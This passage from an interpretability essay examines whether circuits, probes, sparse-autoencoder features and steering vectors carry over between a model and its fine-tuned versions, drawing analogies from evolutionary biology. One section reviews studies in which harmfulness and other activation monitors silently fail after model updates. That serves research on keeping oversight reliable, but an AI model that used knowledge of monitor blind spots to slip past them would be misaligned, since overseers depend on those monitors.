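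Patching activations from one model version into another resembles exchanging control regions between sea squirts, since both test whether one system can use something from another. But the transplanted DNA responded to its new host's proteins, while a patch supplies fixed values that the donor model computed for one prompt. Patching is therefore more like injecting a finished protein, and copying the heads' weights would be closer to transplanting a control region. Researchers would also need to patch in both directions, because a sea squirt transplant that worked in one direction failed in the other.

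Prakash and colleagues studied one task in three descendants and say that more cases are needed to know whether this result is typical. Refusal may be an exception. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three methods for training models to refuse harmful requests: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning about safety, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. According to Tsatsos's summary, the training method determines how a model computes refusal, and some methods produce a distinct mechanism.

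The training data were closely matched but not identical, because learning from pairs required a different set of 11,179 prompts. It is also unclear whether these differences are drift. If the base model could not refuse, each descendant acquired the ability separately, as the copies of BERT did. But earlier work cited by Tsatsos found structure related to refusal in base models, so the descendants may have modified something they inherited. Measuring how often the base model refuses the same prompts would help settle this.

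### One dictionary for two models

Patching a known circuit requires researchers to choose a task first. Crosscoders, which Bayazit and colleagues used to follow features across checkpoints, can search for differences more broadly. They extend the sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features and describes a model's activations on any text as a sum of a few of them. For two models, the crosscoder's single dictionary gives:

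base activations ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

chat activations ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature is active on a given text, and it is the same for both models. The directions b₁ and c₁, each a list of numbers, represent that feature in the base model and the chat model, so a feature can keep its identity even if fine-tuning changes its direction. The formulas omit a constant term.

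Researchers compare the lengths of the two directions to see which model uses a feature:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (|c| − |b|) / max(|c|, |b|))

If the lengths are equal, Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If b has length 0, Δ is 1 and the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. A value of 0 means it appears only in the base model.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer. The features formed three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model and most of the rest shared. Almost all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had directions with little or negative correlation. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned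 model uses these concepts in a new way, but they did not investigate further and describe the work as preliminary.

A feature counts as shared if it is active on the same texts in both models, much as biologists might match genes by where they are active. The two models may still use different circuits to compute it.

### Features that only seem to be new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many apparently new features were artefacts. The problem comes from the penalty that keeps the crosscoder's descriptions short. For each active feature, the penalty is

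f × (|b| + |c|).

This penalty can erase a feature that is weak in one model, an effect that Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature always has an activity of 1, and its real contributions are 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If training minimises the squared error plus the length of each direction, the best lengths are 1.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The feature will seem to exist only in the chat model, even though the base model has it.

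The penalty can also split one concept into two features, an artefact called latent decoupling. A single shared feature incurs a penalty of f × (|b| + |c|). Two separate features, one for each model, incur f|b| + f|c|, which is the same amount, so training does not favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

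To detect both errors, they calculated how much of each feature labelled chat-only would best help explain the base model's activations, then divided this by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. In the Gemma 2 2B base and chat models, the standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed this test.

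A crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, did much better. This rule keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of texts and does not penalise the lengths directly. Splitting a concept into two features takes up an extra place in that fixed number, so training favours shared features.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affected behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, fed the result into the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much its predictions still differed from normal. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model reduced the difference near the start of a response by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the features with the largest effect.

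Over full responses, the activity that even the better crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the models as its features did. About 40% of its chat-only features responded mainly to the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's, which suggests that many of them belong to the new chat behaviour. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different situations, a distinction that is essential for studying drift.

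Crosscoders can also produce other artefacts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, report that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders favour shared features, and instead reserves part of the dictionary for each model. It found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. The two models do not share a base model, but the method could also compare related versions. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, train a dictionary on the original model, rather than a joint one, and then fine-tune it to see which features change.

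### Old probes on new models

A more practical question for many researchers is whether a tool built for one version still works on the next. The simplest such tool is a probe, a decoder trained to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. Several recent studies trained a probe on one version and applied it unchanged to another.

Tsatsos did this with four base models, each with a distilled and an instruction-tuned descendant. The table uses AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The angles measure how far the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts rotated.

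| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled model (rotation) | AUC on instruction-tuned model (rotation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (34.9°) | 0.872 (33.6°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (35.1°) | 0.925 (24.2°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (31.2°) | 0.926 (17.4°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (30.5°) | 0.938 (17.1°) |

The probes worked about as well on the descendants, despite the rotation. This is partly because a probe measures activity along only one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect the score.

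Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. The study tested probes on updated copies of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and probe. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely, reduced a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Duan's probes for personal information showed a large drop in 57% of cases, but the probes built from XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos trained on, showed one in only 8%. Duan also tested six fixed layers, including some where probes may be fragile, while Tsatsos chose layers where the two kinds of prompt were easy to separate. How well a probe keeps working across versions therefore depends on what it detects and which layer it reads.

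A probe can fail on an updated model even when the model still has the information. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller test, mapping the new activations back onto the old ones repaired all 111 failures, although a repair only required recovering half of the lost AUC. The old decoders in Braun and colleagues' linear networks failed in the same way.

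A probe can also fail in practice while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes with those thresholds to 16 public updates, some of them new released versions. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUC did not change by more than 0.0058 in any of the tests.

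AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the scores of harmless and harmful prompts all rose by the same amount. But if the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations would increase the share above a fixed threshold from 1% to about 15%. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts fixed the problem in all nine tests from the first part of the study. Shire and Kim also cite work on OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B in which updating an already fine-tuned model disturbed the threshold less than updating its base model.

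These studies measure whether information remains readable, not whether the model still uses it the same way. Tsatsos did not test the models' behaviour. A working probe is no better evidence of a shared mechanism than matching *Dmbx* activity was in the two sea squirts.

### Feature dictionaries and steering vectors

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often, but not always, work on its fine-tuned version. Tsatsos reports that in a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, an autoencoder trained on the Mistral-7B base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model itself. With the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A later study of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse on the chat models, and that the features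 remained relevant but were active in different patterns.

How well a dictionary transfers between versions also depends on the depth of the layer. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), dictionaries from the Dream-7B base model worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) followed Gemma through successive generations of training. Reconstruction became worse, especially in deeper layers, but tests of individual features gave mixed results. Reconstruction quality is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a particular feature still functions as it did. This matters for studies such as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to interpret its fine-tuned versions.

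Steering vectors are a stronger test, because researchers add them to a model's activations to change what it does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improved mathematical reasoning and swapped them between versions within the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. In base models, vectors from other versions gave only 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors gave.

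The gap between reading and steering also appears when researchers translate directions from one model's coordinates to another's. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that translated probes kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance, while steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) translated vectors that change the language of a response from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 to the 9-billion-parameter one. The translated vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Translation could be useful for versions trained from scratch, but its success would be evidence that the versions have similar representations, not that one descends from the other.

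*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) comes closest to showing compensation. The experiment built a steering edit into a model's weights to change its behaviour, then fine-tuned all the weights. The original behaviour could return even though the edit stayed largely intact, which suggests that a different mechanism was producing it. If the recovered model performs as well as the original, this would be drift through compensation. Researchers could test this by ablating the same components in both models and checking whether the recovered model depends on any that the original does not.

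## Inferring one model's mechanism from another's

Tigges and colleagues concluded that the algorithm in Pythia stayed the same even though the name-mover heads changed during training. Anyone who had defined the mechanism as a list of heads would have concluded from the same data that it had changed. Before applying an explanation of one model to another, researchers therefore have to decide whether they expect the second model to have the same heads, the same steps, or only the same result.

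### Levels at which a process can persist

Biologists have the same difficulty. Love (2024), in *Evolution and Development*, lists the meaning of "conserved mechanisms" among the field's unsolved conceptual puzzles. DiFrisco and Jaeger (2021), in *Homology of process*, point out that biologists lack a good definition of homology for anything between single genes and whole body parts, such as the process that forms an embryo's segments. The table gives their judgement of what has stayed the same in four cases.

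| Level | Vertebrate segments | Insect segments | Segments in one group of flies | Skeleton of sea urchin larvae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Process | Yes | Depends on the comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Gene network | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Individual genes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| DNA sequence | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |

No level stays the same in all four cases. Sea urchin larvae reverse the usual pattern of drift, because the same gene network that originally made the adult skeleton now makes a different structure, the larval skeleton.

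Whether insect segmentation counts as one process or two depends on which species one compares. Grasshoppers add segments one by one at a growing tail end, while fruit flies divide the whole embryo into segments almost at once. The fruit fly's method arose only among insects with complete metamorphosis, and it looks like a new process compared with the grasshopper's. Across all insects, however, both methods derive from one ancestral process. Some beetles and true bugs still form their front segments together and their rear ones in sequence, which helps show how one method could have turned into the other. For two model versions, the equivalent evidence would be a checkpoint between them that uses both the old attention heads and the new ones.

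DiFrisco and Jaeger use the term "causality horizon" for the lowest level at which related species still produce a trait by the same causes. In vertebrate segmentation, the horizon lies at the rhythm of the process, because many of the underlying genes differ between species. By the same reasoning, the horizon for Pythia's name task lies at the three-step algorithm. A researcher could assume with some confidence that a later checkpoint uses the same steps, but would have to identify again which attention heads perform them.

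A difference in process doesn't always mean that anything has evolved. The colonial sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* can grow the same body from an egg or from a bud. According to *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* (Minelli and Valero-Gracia, 2022), gene activity along the two routes is largely distinct, although the organs form in the same relative order. A biologist who compared an embryo of one species with a bud of another could mistake the difference between routes for drift. Researchers who use different prompts for two model versions run a similar risk, since a single network may handle different prompts in different ways.

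### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

The next table illustrates the five respects in which Trott compares circuits. They have no order like that of the levels in the previous table, which run from outcome down to DNA.

| Correspondence | Type of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Both models have heads that do this job | Models of many sizes have induction heads |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | Several specialised circuits start to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens |
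| Positional | The heads are at a similar depth | Induction heads tend to occupy similar relative depths |
| Relational | The heads work with the same kinds of partner | An induction head relies on a previous-token head |
| Configurational | The heads occupy the same region of weight space | No established case for induction heads; the two groups of BERT copies are a whole-model parallel |

Induction heads match in the first four respects. Trott suggests that they recur because training rewards predicting the next token, and finding an earlier occurrence of a token directly helps a model do that. He recommends looking for other mechanisms similarly close to the training objective. On this view, a head that researchers defined by a human concept would be a less promising candidate, because training need not favour dividing the work among heads in that way.

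How informative a match is depends on whether the models share weights. A fine-tuned model inherits the position of every head from its parent and shares its parent's developmental history up to the point where they branch. Matches in these respects are therefore expected, and only a mismatch is very informative.

### Whether a vague description hides every difference

Researchers can seemingly make any difference between models disappear if they can choose the level of description. Every accurate model has the same mechanism when that mechanism is described as "something that reads the sentence and outputs the right name", even though no two models match when described weight by weight.

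One can choose between descriptions by asking which interventions' effects each predicts. The vague description of the name task predicts the answer but not what would happen if someone silenced a head, so it does not describe a mechanism. The three-step algorithm predicts that blocking the information about the repeated name will make the model choose that name more often. A list of heads also predicts which ablations will have this effect.

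The vertebrate segmentation clock shows how a description can be true of two animals but too coarse to predict reliably how each responds to an intervention. In both zebrafish and mice, cells oscillate, exchange signals with their neighbours through Notch, and gradually slow down. But zebrafish cells can oscillate by themselves and use Notch to synchronize, while mouse cells need Notch to start and maintain the oscillations. Blocking Notch should therefore desynchronize zebrafish cells but stop the oscillations in mice.

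The right level of description depends on what someone wants to do with the new version. Someone who wants to remove a behaviour by ablating heads needs to know which heads produce it, but knowing the algorithm may be enough to predict which questions the model will get wrong. They should choose the level before they see the results, because otherwise they can rescue any failed prediction by describing the mechanism more loosely.

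### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who want to use mice to learn how a mechanism works in humans first need to know that the two species are alike in the relevant respects. But if they already know the human mechanism well enough to judge that, they no longer need the mice. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

The circularity is worst when the standard of similarity is strict. *Animal models and conserved processes* adapts such a standard from the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks. The properties that the animal shares with humans must cause the outcome of interest, they must be the only properties that matter to it, and there must be no causally relevant difference between the two species. By this standard, even chimpanzees are not a good enough model of how humans respond to HIV. In neural networks, researchers would have to examine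 every head in Vicuna before using Llama's entity-tracking circuit to explain how Vicuna tracks entities, and by then they would have analysed Vicuna from scratch.

Steel's proposed solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the full mechanism in the model organism, use what they know about related species to identify the stages most likely to differ, and compare only those stages in the target. They can often save more work by checking a late stage that all the earlier ones feed into, because an important difference at an earlier stage should affect it.

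The position-transmitter heads in the Llama circuit are such a stage. If they carry the same information in a new version, the earlier heads have presumably supplied it. This is good evidence that the old explanation still applies from that point on, but poor evidence about how the earlier heads work, since they may have drifted. Comparative process tracing is therefore better suited to predicting an effect in a new system than to establishing that the whole mechanism is the same.

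The method also depends on knowing where differences are likely, and few published comparisons of model versions could show this. But anyone with a model's weights can ablate its heads directly, which no one could do to a human patient. For open models, an old explanation can therefore serve as a list of hypotheses to test. Outsiders studying a closed model can't intervene on it, so the circle is as much of a problem for them as it is in medicine.

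Trott considers a related objection, that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model and make extrapolation unnecessary. He replies that researchers would still need terms to describe how those circuits resemble one another.

### Gene swaps that work only in part

Biologists had good reasons to trust animal models. *Use with caution* (Lynch, 2009) describes some of the experiments behind that trust. For example, the mouse gene *Pax6* can make a fruit fly grow a well-formed compound eye, although fly and mouse eyes are built very differently.

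More detailed swaps gave mixed results. Fruit flies need the gene *tinman* to start forming a heart, and mice have a counterpart called *Nkx2.5*. When researchers put the mouse gene into flies without *tinman*, it fully restored the activity of one target gene and partly restored that of another, but had no effect on two more. The human *Otx* genes could replace the fly gene *otd* in the developing nervous system. In mice, *otd* performed most of the functions of *Otx* but could not restore the midbrain, the folds of the cerebellum or one of the canals of the inner ear.

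Researchers also raised the activity of each gene in flies. *otd* affected 287 genes and the mammalian *Otx2* affected 682, with only 90 in common. So two genes can be interchangeable for one outcome while affecting largely different sets of genes. Similarly, a patch between model versions could restore the right answer while its other effects differ from those of the component it replaces, so researchers should measure those effects too.

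Lynch cites a comparison of 120 genes that are essential in humans, meaning that their loss is associated with infertility or death before puberty. About 22% were not essential in mice. One is the gene for acrosin, an enzyme that helps sperm enter the egg. Researchers have linked it to infertility in men, but male mice without it are fertile, perhaps because mouse sperm contain other enzymes that do the same job.

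The same figure means that about 78% of the genes were essential in both species, so the mouse is a good first guess. But that guess fails about one time in five, so it is not a sound basis for a claim about any particular gene. Lynch therefore recommends checking the assumption case by case, and more carefully as the evolutionary distance grows.

### How much difference to expect

Lynch's advice about distance raises the question of how much divergence is normal. McColgan and DiFrisco propose that biologists work out null hypotheses about how much the genetics of a trait should differ by default between species a given evolutionary distance apart. Researchers could then tell whether a difference is unusual for species that far apart.

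McColgan and DiFrisco also expect neutral drift to depend on the mutation rate, population size and the strength of selection, so an estimate would need these inputs as well as distance. Control regions tend to change more readily than the protein-coding parts of genes, so each needs its own estimate. Drift also varies between traits and seems to be especially common in sex determination. One group of frogs, for example, has at least seven systems for determining sex.

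The evidence so far shows, at best, a rough trend for more closely related species to develop more similarly. *Similarities of developmental gene expression changes in the brain* found that changes in gene activity during brain development in rhesus monkeys, mice and zebrafish were significantly similar to those in humans, while those in fruit flies were not. The results tended to follow this trend, but the data did not cover the same brain regions or stages in every species. *Screens in fly and beetle reveal vastly divergent gene sets* reports that a fly and a beetle, both insects, differ greatly in which genes they need for developmental processes.

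None of these biologists applies the idea to neural networks, but doing so would be straightforward. Researchers could measure how far the circuits of many pairs of related models overlap on one task, then plot each pair's overlap against the amount of training since the two models separated. They would need separate curves for different tasks and model sizes, since both affected how much the circuits in Pythia changed. A low overlap would then stand out after a short period of fine-tuning, but might not after a trillion tokens of further training.

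### One network with several correct explanations

Any such curve relies on the assumption that there is only one circuit for a search to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network has only one explanation that meets the field's standards. The paper borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

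One of their tasks was the logical function XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it. The table shows the intermediate steps of two simple ones.

| Input *a* | Input *b* | *a* or *b* | Both | Only *a* | Only *b* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

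Two algorithms can compute the exclusive or of *a* and *b* through different intermediate steps. One calculates "*a* or *b*" and "both", and returns 1 if the first is true and the second is false. The other calculates "only *a*" and "only *b*", and returns 1 if either is true.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR perfectly. Because it was so small, they could check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search that might miss some. They tried two strategies:

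- Starting from the network, they looked for parts of it that could compute XOR alone, and then for logical steps that fitted the activity of the units. Many circuits worked perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.
- Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of units that stood for its intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed those units and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

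Some of this variety is harmless, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which units carry out the same algorithm. The two perfectly matching algorithms are a more serious problem, because intervention was supposed to show which description is correct. However, each test changed only the units that the algorithm in question had assigned to its steps. Both algorithms can therefore pass their own tests, and neither result rules out the other algorithm.

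Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic response of requiring only that an explanation predict a network's behaviour or let people control it. For those who want a single explanation, they also consider stricter criteria and a framework in which several kinds of evidence must agree. Nobody can check every circuit in a large language model, so it is unclear how many explanations such a model would have.

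When researchers compare two versions of a network, a method may return one valid circuit for the first and a different valid circuit for the second, even if the network has barely changed. Researchers need to know how much a method's results vary on the same model before they interpret a difference between the circuits it finds in two models.

### An invented comparison of two versions

Suppose version 2 is a fine-tuned copy of version 1, so their heads can be matched by number. Each version has 400 heads and scores 90% on the same test. A search returns the 20 heads that seem to matter most for the task. The overlap between two searches is the number of heads that both return, divided by 20.

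The researchers first run the search several times on version 1, using a fresh sample of questions each time. On average, two runs share 16 of their 20 heads, an overlap of 0.80, and pairs range from 0.70 to 0.90. The range is the same in version 2. Two random sets of 20 heads would share one head on average, an overlap of 0.05.

An overlap of 0.75 between searches of the two versions is weak evidence of change, since many pairs of runs on a single version agree no better. An overlap of 0.30 is much stronger evidence, because it is far lower than the overlap between any runs on a single version. Dividing the overlap by 0.80 gives a rough estimate of how much of the circuit has survived, provided that the search finds new heads as reliably as old ones. The estimate is 94% for an overlap of 0.75, or about one head replaced out of 20, and about 38% for an overlap of 0.30, or 12 to 13 heads replaced.

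Even an overlap of 0.30 does not prove that the mechanism has changed, because repeating a search reveals random error but not a consistent bias. For example, a model may have pairs of heads that do the same job, and the search may always keep the stronger head in each pair. If one head supplies 51% of the effect and its partner 49%, every search of version 1 will select the first. A tiny shift in version 2 could reverse the order, and every search would then select the second.

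Matched ablations can distinguish these possibilities. At an overlap of 0.30, the searches find six heads in both versions, 14 "old" heads only in version 1, and 14 "new" heads only in version 2. The researchers silence the old heads in both versions, then the new heads in both, and finally both groups together in version 2. The table shows some possible results.

| Version 1 without old heads | Version 1 without new heads | Version 2 without old heads | Version 2 without new heads | Version 2 without either | Most likely meaning |
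|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | Version 2 depends on the new heads instead of the old ones |
| 30% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 30% | Version 2 can use either group |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% | Both versions use both groups, and the searches picked different members |
| 30% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | Version 2 relies on heads that the search missed, or other heads take over |

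Only the first row is a clear case of qualitative drift. The second looks like the middle stage of the neutral route, and the low overlap in the third came from the search.

The ablations must be equally thorough in both versions, unlike the gene suppression in the worm screen by Verster and colleagues. The researchers could replace each head's output with that head's average output in the same version. As a control, they could silence 14 random heads from the same layers.

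If the result matches the first row, the researchers still need to test whether the new heads send the same signal as the old ones. They give one version a question with a different answer and copy its activity into the other version. They patch a layer after both groups of heads but before the model has retrieved the answer, since a later patch would copy the answer itself. They then count how often the receiving version switches to the donor's answer and compare that rate with the rate for patches within a single version. Suppose patches within a single version succeed 80% of the time in both versions.

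| From version 1 to 2 | From version 2 to 1 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Different heads send a signal that both versions can use |
| 80% | 10% | Version 2 can still use the old signal, but version 1 cannot use the new one |
| 10% | 80% | Version 1 can use the new signal, but version 2 can no longer use the old one |
| 10% | 10% | The versions encode the signal differently, or they use different algorithms |

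As with the sea squirts, a test in only one direction would be misleading in the two middle rows.

The last row needs one more test. The researchers can use other text to fit a translation from one version's activity to the other's, then repeat the patches with translated activity. If the translated patches succeed, the versions probably differ only in how they encode the signal, and the researchers can keep the old account of the steps. If they fail, either the translation is poor or the algorithm has changed, and the researchers will have to analyse version 2 from scratch.
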